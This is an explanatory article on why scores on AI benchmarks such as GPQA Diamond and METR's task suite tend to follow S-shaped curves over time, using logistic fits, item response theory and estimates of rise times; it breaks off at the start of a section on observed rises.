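# The shape of progress on a single AI benchmark: slow start, rapid rise and plateau

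## What a benchmark progress curve shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, on which researchers test many AI models under the same rules. It lets them compare models and track progress over the years. In most benchmarks, a program marks each item right or wrong, and a model's score is the percentage it got right. The best scores plotted against time often form a stretched S, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau.

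A model's score on GPQA Diamond, a common test of scientific reasoning, comes from its answers to 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", because the question writers wanted questions that a web search would not settle. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the testing company Vals AI, the set contains only questions that expert validators answered correctly and that no more than one of three non-experts got right. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, a technical document from March 2024, describes these non-experts as experts from other fields who spent more than 30 minutes on each problem with full internet access. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the two levels apart. Published scores for human experts range from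 65% in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* to 81.2% in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

The tester's prompt tells the model to reason first and then state one letter in a set phrase. A program looks for that phrase and compares the letter with the answer key. Each item is worth about half a percentage point. Random guessing scores 25% on average, the chance level, but a model can score lower. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, measured a mean accuracy of 15% over 16 runs for Yi-34B-Chat, which lost credit because its answers did not follow the required format.

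Other details of the set-up also affect the score. Claude 3 Opus scored about six points higher on GPQA Diamond when Anthropic had it answer each question 32 times and used the most common answer. Anthropic's figure for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ten points higher than the mean of Epoch AI's 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings, which testers often do not publish. Gaps that large seem unusual. When Epoch AI later compared its own results with published scores for the leading models of eight developers, none differed by more than three points, roughly the standard error of its measurements.

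### From scores to a curve

A progress curve plots the frontier score over time. The frontier score on a given date is the highest score of any model released by then. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls this line the frontier envelope and defines it as a running maximum. If four models in turn score 40%, 55%, 50% and 62%, the frontier score is 40%, then 55%, 55% and 62%. The line never falls, because a weaker new model leaves it where it is. On Vals AI's table, for instance, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, was still in first place on 1 September, ahead of later releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

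Because the curve is a running maximum, frontier scores tend to be a little too high. A lucky run that sets a record stays on the curve until a better result passes it, while unlucky runs don't appear. This happens especially when testers try many models of nearly equal strength.

GPQA Diamond's curve begins in November 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4 at 35.7%, a figure that Anthropic quotes from the benchmark's original paper. The latest frontier score is 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers in 198, which Artificial Analysis measured for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 60.6-point rise between them could be a straight line, a few large jumps or an S-curve.

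People who call such curves S-shaped have three phases in mind:

- During the slow start the score lies near the floor, the region at or near the chance level (or near zero, where guessing is useless) in which the score cannot tell weak models apart.
- During the rapid rise each generation of models solves many items that the previous one missed.
- On the plateau the frontier score hardly moves, most often because it is close to the ceiling, the highest score that a flawless model could get. Faulty items can push the ceiling below 100%.

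Stanford HAI calls a benchmark saturated when scores are so high that the test can no longer distinguish between models. GPQA Diamond has reached that point. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and the first 25 entries in its table are within about five points of each other, or roughly ten questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the benchmark as clearly saturated after remarkable staying power.

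Some accounts of benchmark progress do not include a slow start. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) cites earlier work showing that scores rise quickly soon after a benchmark's release and then level off. GPQA Diamond looks more like this, since GPT-4 already scored more than ten points above chance when the benchmark was released. A slow start appears only if a benchmark was almost impossible for the models available at its release.

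### The logistic curve and the logit

The standard mathematical S is the logistic curve:

score(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is time, and three parameters fix the curve. L is the asymptote, the level the curve approaches but never reaches. The growth rate k determines how steeply the curve rises. The midpoint t0 is the date when the curve reaches half of L. It is also the inflection point, where the curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down. Long before t0, the score grows almost exponentially, by a nearly constant percentage each month. Around t0, the curve is almost straight and gains kL/4 per unit of time. Long after t0, the remaining distance to L shrinks by a nearly constant percentage each month. If guessing earns points on a benchmark, the formula needs a fourth parameter, the score expected from guessing.

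The asymptote of a progress curve is an estimate, made by fitting the curve to the scores so far, and it can differ from the benchmark's actual ceiling, which depends on the items and answer key. Krakauer fitted a logistic curve to eight record scores on GPQA Diamond, using data that ended in December 2025, and got an asymptote of 92%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored four points higher. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the best fit was a Gompertz curve, which is similar to the logistic but asymmetric. Its asymptote was 104%, an impossible score.

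When a logistic curve runs from 0 to 1, a simple transformation straightens it. The logit of a score p, written as a fraction, is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

or the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Along a logistic curve with L = 1 the logit equals k(t − t0), which is a straight line in time.

| Score | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −2.20 | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 |

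The thirty points from 50% to 80% cover 1.39 units on this scale. The next ten points cover another 0.81.

### What five points are worth

On a benchmark of GPQA Diamond's size, five percentage points are always about ten questions, but the distance they cover on the logit scale depends on the starting score. A rise from 47.5% to 52.5% covers 0.20 units, while a rise from 5% to 10% or from 90% to 95% covers 0.75. On a logistic curve, five points near either end therefore take almost four times as long as five points in the middle, even though the growth rate is constant.

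A five-point gain also means different things at the low and high ends of the scale. A model that goes from 5% to 10% has doubled its right answers, but on a multiple-choice test, scores that low reflect formatting or luck more than knowledge of science. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, and some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Simpler ways of normalising scores lose these distinctions. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) divides the gain of each new record by the difference between a benchmark's first and best results, so five points on a given benchmark count the same at any score.

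This matters because people infer slowdowns and leaps in AI from such curves. In early 2026 the management professor Ethan Mollick drew exponential curves through the scores on four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, as evidence that AI was improving exponentially. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply on Substack, pointed out that an exponential curve soon passes 100%, the maximum score, and that the eight newest models on the GPQA chart all lay below the fitted curve. It concluded that the chart, taken at face value, was evidence that improvement in AI was slowing.

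The objection to the exponential fit is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. A score near its ceiling has to rise more slowly even if the models keep improving at the same rate. To get around this problem, the reply uses the other three benchmarks, but these have only five to nine data points each. With so few points, it is hard to tell a logistic curve from a straight line.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against the habit of expecting a trend to flatten soon (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). It accepts that no process can grow forever, but denies that growth must slow just when someone happens to be looking. For example, forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, and for years it did not. The argument is strongest for trends without a known upper limit. The upper limit of a percentage score is roughly known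 in advance, so the flattening of a benchmark curve is much easier to foresee than a slowdown in AI as a whole, and is weak evidence of such a slowdown.

### Time, compute and capability

The claim that benchmark scores are S-shaped can refer to scores plotted against time, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two relationships as roughly sigmoidal and builds the third into a statistical model. The three are related, but a benchmark's scores can be S-shaped against one of these measures and not against another.

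A progress curve plots benchmark scores against time, so it combines the effects of everything that changes from year to year, including bigger training runs, better algorithms and the effort developers put into a particular benchmark.

For compute, the most detailed evidence comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They gathered results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and estimated, for each amount of compute, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. To these estimates they fitted the curve

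score(z) = y0 + L / (1 + exp(−(a + βz)))

where y0 is the floor, L is now the height of the climb above it, and z is the base-10 logarithm of compute. The logarithm is essential, because each step along this axis means ten times as much computation. The researchers then checked curves from one period against models from the next. The share of new models under the curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. A more flexible rising curve did slightly worse than the S, at 2.4.

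On four of the six benchmarks, the curve of score against compute barely moved from period to period. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, it kept shifting upward, so newer models scored higher for the same compute. When the curve shifts like this, its S shape does not determine the shape of progress over time, because scores change with both the shift and the amount of compute models use.

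Capability is harder to pin down, because nobody can observe it directly. Ho and colleagues infer it from many benchmarks at once, with the equation

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

in which C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, or how fast the score changes as capability rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Neither release dates nor compute enter the calculation. The same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale of model capability.

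The equation assumes that scores follow an S-curve as capability rises. For a single benchmark this assumption would mean very little, because capability has no natural unit and one could stretch the axis until any rising curve became an S. It becomes a substantive claim when many benchmarks must share one capability scale, as they did here for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounted for 81% of the variation on average. That is a good fit, but some models still do better on particular benchmarks than their general capability predicts, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

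Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models grew roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 of their units a year. If capability grows at a constant rate g, the S-curve of score against capability becomes a logistic curve in time, with growth rate k = αg. If g doubled, scores on the same benchmark would rise from low to near the maximum in half the time. If g fell to zero, the score would stop at its current level, whether that was 40% or 95%.

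## How the spread of question difficulty produces an S-shape

Ho and colleagues used an equation that assumes a benchmark's score follows an S-curve as capability rises. The usual reason for expecting this is that items differ in difficulty. On a typical benchmark, a few items are easy, most are of medium difficulty and a few are very hard. The score rises slowly while models can solve only the easy items, faster when they start solving the many medium ones, and slowly again when only the hardest are left.

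The exact curve depends on how capability grows over time, how the chance of solving an item changes with the gap between capability and difficulty, and how the difficulties are distributed. In the simplest version, each item is a hurdle. Capability and difficulty lie on the same scale, and a model solves every item that is easier than its capability and no others. Its score is then the share of items whose difficulty lies below its capability, and the speed of the curve is a product of two numbers:

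points gained per month = (percentage of items per unit of difficulty, at the current capability) × (units of capability gained per month)

If question difficulties form a bell curve and capability grows at a steady rate, the monthly gain in score is small, then large, then small again. The score is the sum of these gains, so it follows an S-shaped curve.

### The item response formulas

Real items are not such clean hurdles. A model may solve an item in one run and fail it in the next, and it may find one of two equally hard items easier than the other. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, therefore works with probabilities. Its simplest formula, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

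P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance of a right answer, θ is the test-taker's ability (for AI, the model's capability) and b is the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher.

The two-parameter model adds a number a, the item's discrimination:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The larger a is, the more sharply the item separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. When a is very large, the item becomes a hurdle again. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with two more parameters, one for lucky guesses and one for items that even the strongest models sometimes miss.

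A benchmark's expected score is the average of P over all its items. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution (the standard bell curve) and all items have the same discrimination, this average is very close to

score ≈ Φ((θ − μ) / √(σ² + (1.7/a)²))

In this formula, μ is the mean difficulty of the items and σ is the standard deviation, so about two-thirds of the items lie within σ of the mean. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

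The number 1.7 appears because a logistic curve with discrimination a stays within about one percentage point of the normal curve Φ(a(θ − b)/1.7). That normal curve gives the chance of success when the difficulty of an item varies randomly between attempts, following a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.7/a. The difficulty a model faces on any attempt is then the sum of two independent normal quantities, the item's own difficulty and this random variation. Their variances (squared standard deviations) add, which gives the expression under the square root.

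The square root sets the width of the S. The curve is wider when the items vary more in difficulty, or when the chance of answering each item correctly rises more gradually with capability. These two causes cannot be distinguished from the benchmark's total score. The slope α used by Ho and colleagues is roughly 1.7 divided by the whole square root in the formula above, so a low α can mean that the tasks are widely spread in difficulty, as they interpret it, or that individual items separate models poorly.

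### A ten-item benchmark

A ten-item benchmark might have one item of difficulty 3, two of difficulty 4, four of difficulty 5, two of difficulty 6 and one of difficulty 7. If a model solves only the items whose difficulty is below its capability, and solves all of those, a model with capability 4.5 solves the three easiest and scores 30%. A model with capability 5.5 solves seven and scores 70%.

With the one-parameter formula, the model at capability 5.5 has a 92% chance of answering the easiest item correctly, 82% for each item of difficulty 4, 62% for each of difficulty 5, 38% for each of difficulty 6 and 18% for the hardest. These chances add up to 5.99 expected right answers, or a score of 60%. The same calculation at other capabilities gives the middle row of this table.

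| Capability | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if items are hurdles | 0% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Score with the one-parameter formula | 5% | 11% | 23% | 40% | 60% | 77% | 89% | 95% |
| Score from the normal approximation | 4% | 11% | 23% | 40% | 60% | 77% | 89% | 96% |

Both versions produce an S-shaped curve, but the gradual one is much wider. With μ = 5, σ = 1.1 and a = 1, the approximation stays within about a point of the exact sum, even though ten items form only a rough bell curve.

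### Changing the ingredients

If all ten items had difficulty 5, the score would jump from 0% to 100% in a single step if the items were hurdles. If they were gradual, the benchmark's curve would be the same as a single item's, rising from 20% to 80% over 2.8 units of capability instead of 3.4. An S-shape therefore doesn't strictly require a spread of difficulties, though the spread matters most when individual items are sharp.

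If item difficulties were evenly spaced from 1 to 10, each unit of capability would add one item and the score would rise in a straight line. The line would curve at its ends if the chance of solving each item rose gradually with capability. The research organisation METR has a test suite with nearly even spacing. Its software and research tasks take human professionals between one second and 16 hours, a range of nearly 16 doublings, so perfectly even spacing on that scale would make each doubling worth about six percentage points. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, found that a model's total score rises by about six points each time its time horizon doubles. The line bends slightly near 25%, where a set of very short tasks ends and a set of longer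 ones begins. Because METR calculates the horizon from the same runs as the score, the straight line mostly reflects how METR's tasks are spaced.

When items cluster at two levels of difficulty, the score rises in two steps. With five items at difficulty 3 and five at difficulty 9, the score in the gradual version rises by about 13 points per unit of capability at each cluster, but by only 4.5 points midway between them, where the score is 50%. With sharper items, the score would be almost flat in the middle. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the models had stalled, even though their capability had grown at the same rate throughout.

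Changes in the speed of capability growth make the S lopsided. Suppose that capability on the original ten-item benchmark, measured every six months, is 1.5, 2, 3, 4.5, 6.5 and then 9, so that each increase is larger than the last. The scores are 5%, 7%, 16%, 40%, 77% and 97%, with a drawn-out start and an abrupt finish.

A steady rate of growth could produce the same scores if the easy items were spaced far apart and the hard ones close together. The shape of one benchmark's curve is therefore weak evidence of whether AI is speeding up, unless the difficulty of its items is known separately. Lewis raises a related problem for indices that combine many benchmarks. Designers choose items that distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in how they build benchmarks can look like a change in the models.

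### Why success on one item changes gradually

The formulas assume, without explanation, that the chance of solving an item rises along an S-curve. Two simple models offer an explanation for long tasks, such as programming jobs. Both were proposed to explain METR's data, and both measure a task's difficulty by the time a human needs to complete it.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. As a formula,

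P = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the task and T the agent's 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The reasoning is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them ruins the whole. Statisticians call the failure rate a hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model.

Ord's curve looks like a falling S when plotted against the logarithm of task length. It also fits the item response framework, because setting capability θ = ln T and difficulty b = ln t turns the formula into 2^(−exp(−(θ − b))), which depends only on capability minus difficulty. As capability rises, the success rate on a given task follows a Gompertz curve, the lopsided S that fitted HumanEval best. This curve leaves the bottom quickly and approaches the top slowly.

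Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, starts from a different intuition: a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard subtask, and the hardest subtask decides the outcome. To turn this into a formula, Hilton gives the task n_T random numbers and the model n_M random numbers from the same distribution. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Each of the n_M + n_T numbers is equally likely to be the highest of all, so the chance of success is

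P = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

This is exactly the one-parameter formula, with θ = ln n_M and b = ln n_T. If n_T is proportional to the task's length t, the formula becomes 1/(1 + t/T). The Bradley–Terry model in Hilton's title uses the same formula to predict who wins a game of chess.

The two models make similar predictions for short tasks and very different ones for long tasks:

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | 1/10 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
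|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with a constant hazard (Ord) | 93% | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Success rate if the hardest subtask decides (Hilton) | 91% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 9% |

In Ord's model, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. In Hilton's model, the ratio is 0.25. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, but Ord considers 0.32 to be within the margin of error.

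Hilton's model also predicts that the fitted curve should have a steepness of 1 for every AI model, in units of the natural logarithm of task length. Hilton ran METR's code on 14 AI models and got values from 0.71 to 1.13, with an average of 0.86. Errors in the estimated task lengths would flatten the curves and could explain why most values are below 1.

Neither model is realistic, because Ord's leaves out that agents can recover from small mistakes and Hilton's leaves out that they can fail on subtasks other than the hardest. Ord replied to Hilton that the constant hazard rate was a first-order approximation and that he expected something better to replace it.

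According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord gave up his assumption of a constant failure rate after an analysis that allowed the rate to change during a task found that it fell as the task went on. The paper shows that this finding doesn't rule out a constant rate, because some tasks may be riskier per minute than others. Agents fail the risky ones early, so the average failure rate falls with length even if the rate within each task is constant. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

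The two models can even give the same curve. If failure rates vary across tasks following an exponential distribution, with many low rates and few high ones, the average of Ord's curves is 1/(1 + t/T), which is Hilton's formula. Even perfect data on success against task length therefore cannot show which mechanism is at work.

When METR ran a model on the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, according to a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites. If the runs were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%. Much of what looks like chance therefore comes from stable differences between tasks, which human working time doesn't capture.

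Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. In four experiments with two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on those first steps. The longer lists in the longer tasks seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. On these artificial tasks, at least, a long task was harder than a series of short ones, contrary to the simplest reading of Ord's model.

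The choice between the models affects the shape of a whole benchmark's curve less than the shape of a single task's curve. Both models give a rising S, and averaging over items of different difficulty smooths out much of the asymmetry in Ord's version.

### Checking the explanation against real benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, which is built from real bug reports, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. According to Epoch AI, 39% of the tasks would take less than 15 minutes and around 90% would take less than an hour. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of task length follows a bell curve, matches these figures if the median is about 19 minutes and roughly two-thirds of the tasks take between 8 and 47 minutes. Most tasks therefore lie within a fairly narrow range, although two cut-off points are not enough to prove that the distribution is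 log-normal.

That range is too narrow to produce most of the S. On the natural-logarithm scale, σ is about 0.89. For the discrimination a, one can use the average for METR's own tasks, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts at roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, or 0.87 per unit of the natural logarithm. Then σ² is 0.8 and (1.7/a)² is 3.8, so the spread of task lengths contributes only about a sixth of the total under the square root. The rest comes from the gradual response to tasks of equal length. The explanation may still hold, because tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty, as METR's repeated runs suggest. But task lengths alone are a poor predictor of how wide the S will be.

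How well human time measures difficulty also varies between benchmarks. METR looked at nine and found a strong relationship on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, but a weak one on Video-MME, a set of questions about videos. On Video-MME, METR used video length as a rough substitute for human time. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of the questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On GPQA Diamond, human time seemed to predict the failures of the older GPT-4 Turbo well, but those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly.

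If this explanation is right, models should also differ most on items near their level, since all of them solve the easiest items and none solve the hardest. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI found the clearest differences between models on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour.

Mathematics competitions allow a more direct check, because experts rate the difficulty of the problems for humans. In 2025 Epoch AI sorted problems from three competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), into ratings from 2 to 9 and compared the results of leading models:

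| Difficulty rating | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | several models above 95% at each rating |
| 6 | best score 69%, by GPT-5 |
| 7 | every problem solved at least once, but not reliably |
| 8 | both IMO problems solved by the models that reached gold-medal level |
| 9 | no problem solved |

The results look like a snapshot of capability moving through a range of difficulties, with nearly full marks on the easier problems, partial success in the middle and no success on the hardest. GPT-5's 69% also shows that the boundary is gradual. It solved every problem with rating 6 at least once in four attempts. The samples are tiny, though, with four problems at rating 6 and three at rating 9. The results for the highest ratings also come partly from unreleased models and from developers' own reports.

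Zhou and colleagues tested item response theory on a larger scale, using the answers of 12 language models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They hid some of the answers and used the four-parameter formula to predict whether each was right. About 72% of the predictions were correct with standard estimation methods, and 80% when a neural network estimated the same parameters. Capability and a few properties of each item thus explain much of the pattern of answers, but 12 models are too few to reveal much about the exact shape of any one item's curve.

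The broadest test is by Ho and colleagues, who fitted S-curves to 1,324 scores. The curves explain 81% of the variation on average, or 71% when benchmarks with 26 to 40 scores are included. The fit was poor on GeoBench, where models guess locations from images, probably because some developers' models are better with images than their general capability suggests. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, most scores were so low that they gave little information about the rest of the curve. The study used only total scores, so it tests whether benchmarks follow S-curves but not whether a spread of question difficulty causes them.

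### Does it have to be a logistic curve?

Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve as a smooth version of a straight line, in which a score rises steadily with capability between limits of 0% and 100%, rather than because the data required it. In an appendix, they also fitted the straight line with cut-off ends, and the two shapes matched the data almost equally well. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic, while another standard measure of fit slightly favoured the logistic.

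Lewis objects that several kinds of curve fit benchmark scores equally well, and that they differ mainly near 0% and 100%, where the data are noisiest. In chess, it took a great many games to show that weaker players beat stronger ones more often than a normal curve predicted, which led rating systems to switch to a logistic curve. AI benchmarks provide far fewer results for choosing between curves. Lewis also doubts that benchmarks as different as chess puzzles and science questions should all share one shape.

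*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates how little scores near the top reveal about a model's ability. It found that S-curves fit the benchmarks it examined fairly well, but that its simple assumption about noise did not hold at the ends of the curves. It estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, would locate a model on the Epoch Capabilities Index to within 0.75 points, compared with 4 points for a score of 95%.

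Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* gives a theorem that supports using the logistic curve. It assumes that an AI model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the model's capability minus the question's difficulty. Under that assumption, the curve must be logistic if the number of right answers is to capture all the information the answers give about capability. This is a reason to want questions that fit this pattern, but real questions often don't, since some separate models much better than others.

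The objection is right about the exact curve, but the general S-shape still holds. The logistic, the normal curve and the straight line with cut-off ends are all flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top. The choice of curve does affect predictions about the last few points. Suppose capability grows steadily and a score takes one year to go from 50% to 80%. Counting from the 50% mark, the score would reach 99% after 1.6 years on the straight line, 2.8 years on the normal curve and 3.3 years on the logistic.

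## How long the rise lasts

The length of the rise depends on the benchmark's slope and on how much capability the best models gain each year. Rise time here means the time the frontier score takes to go from 20% to 80%. On the logit scale, 20% lies at −ln 4 and 80% at +ln 4, so the distance between them is 2 ln 4, or 2.77 units. In the equation that Ho and colleagues use, each unit of capability adds α to the logit of the score. If capability grows by g units a year, the logit grows by αg a year, and dividing distance by speed gives

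rise time = 2 ln 4 / (αg) ≈ 2.77 / (αg)

The distance from 10% to 90% is 2 ln 9, or 4.39 units, so

time from 10% to 90% = 2 ln 9 / (αg) ≈ 4.39 / (αg)

The wider range covers a third more percentage points but takes 58% longer to cross, because the score moves slowly near the ends. Neither formula includes the benchmark's difficulty. A harder benchmark starts its rise later, but the rise takes just as long if the slope and the pace of progress are the same.

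### Two published slopes

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, that have the same difficulty but very different slopes. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that Epoch AI fixes by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. In WeirdML, models have to write machine-learning code for unusual datasets.

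| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Rise time at 6 points a year | 5.8 years | 2.2 years |
| Rise time at 14 points a year | 2.5 years | 11 months |
| Rise time at 22 points a year | 19 months | 7 months |

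The last three rows apply the formula to three rates of progress. ARC-AGI's 13 points are about two-thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, while WeirdML's 35 are nearly twice that gap. At 14 points a year, scores would take 18 months to rise from 10% to 90% on ARC-AGI and almost four years on WeirdML.

On benchmarks where guessing earns points, the 20% and 80% are adjusted scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index first rescales such scores so that the chance level becomes zero. On GPQA Diamond, a rise from 20% to 80% in the adjusted score is a rise from 40% to 85% in the unadjusted score.

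### The current rate of progress

The rate of 14 points a year comes from Epoch AI, which fitted a straight line to the record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026, using data as of 1 September 2026. The period begins with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split the record at April 2024 and found a rate of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after.

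On the newer trend line, the frontier's expected score on ARC-AGI passed 20% in October 2024 and 80% in late September 2025. These dates come from a smooth average, but the actual scores include a sudden jump.

Fourteen points a year is probably too low for late 2026. The trend line reaches 168.0 on 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, at the top of that range. The record in October 2025 was GPT-5 Pro's 150.3, so the top score rose almost 24 points in 13 months, or about 22 a year. This rate is rough because it compares only two models and Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new results come in.

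Other evidence points to faster progress. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The ECI frontier gained about 15 points a year in that earlier period, so 22 points a year would be about 1.5 times as fast, near the lower end of METR's interval. Outsiders cannot check the estimate in detail because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

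If the pace has doubled, every rise takes half as long as before. A benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope would go from 20% to 80% in about five months, which is less than the time between some developers' major releases. Its curve would then consist of two or three jumps, too few to distinguish an S-curve from a series of steps.

### The rise in task lengths

For benchmarks made of long tasks, one can do the same calculation without an index. Suppose that the logarithms of the task lengths, to base 2, follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, so that s counts doublings. Suppose also that models solve every task shorter than their time horizon and no others. The score is then 20% when the horizon lies 0.84 standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve, and 80% when it lies 0.84 above. The horizon has to double 1.68·s times in between. If each doubling takes d months,

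rise time ≈ 1.7 · s · d

(The 1.7 that converts logistic curves to normal ones is a different number, and the likeness is a coincidence.)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, puts the doubling time d at 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for those released since 2024. Newer values are hard to obtain because the tasks are too easy for the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also described these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

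The log-normal distribution that matches SWE-bench Verified's task lengths has a standard deviation of about 1.3 doublings. The formula gives a rise of six months with the 89-day doubling time and nine months with the 131-day one.

Those figures are too short, because a model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer rather than dropping to zero at a particular length. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and gives mixed results on the rest. Including this gradual decline, as estimated from METR's tasks, raises the effective standard deviation for SWE-bench Verified from 1.3 to 3.1 doublings. The rise then takes 15 months at the faster pace and 22 at the slower one, more than twice the simple estimate.

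Scores on METR's own task suite rise very slowly, by about six points each time the time horizon doubles. A gain of sixty points therefore takes ten doublings, which is about two and a half years if each doubling takes 89 days and three and a half years if each takes 131.

The doubling time is uncertain, though some errors affect it less than others. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined errors in the human completion times, none of which changed the doubling time by 10% or more. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which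 would change the estimated date of a benchmark's rise but not how long the rise lasts.

A more basic problem is that successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, the same for all models, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

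If this also holds for SWE-bench Verified, most of its tasks lie on or near the flat stretch, so their lengths are a poor guide to the spread of difficulty that s should, strictly speaking, measure.

### Three observed rises

Converting real scores to logits makes it possible to compare records that start and end at different levels. The rate is

logits per year = (logit of last score − logit of first score) / years between them

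and 2.77 divided by this rate gives the rise time for a steady logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

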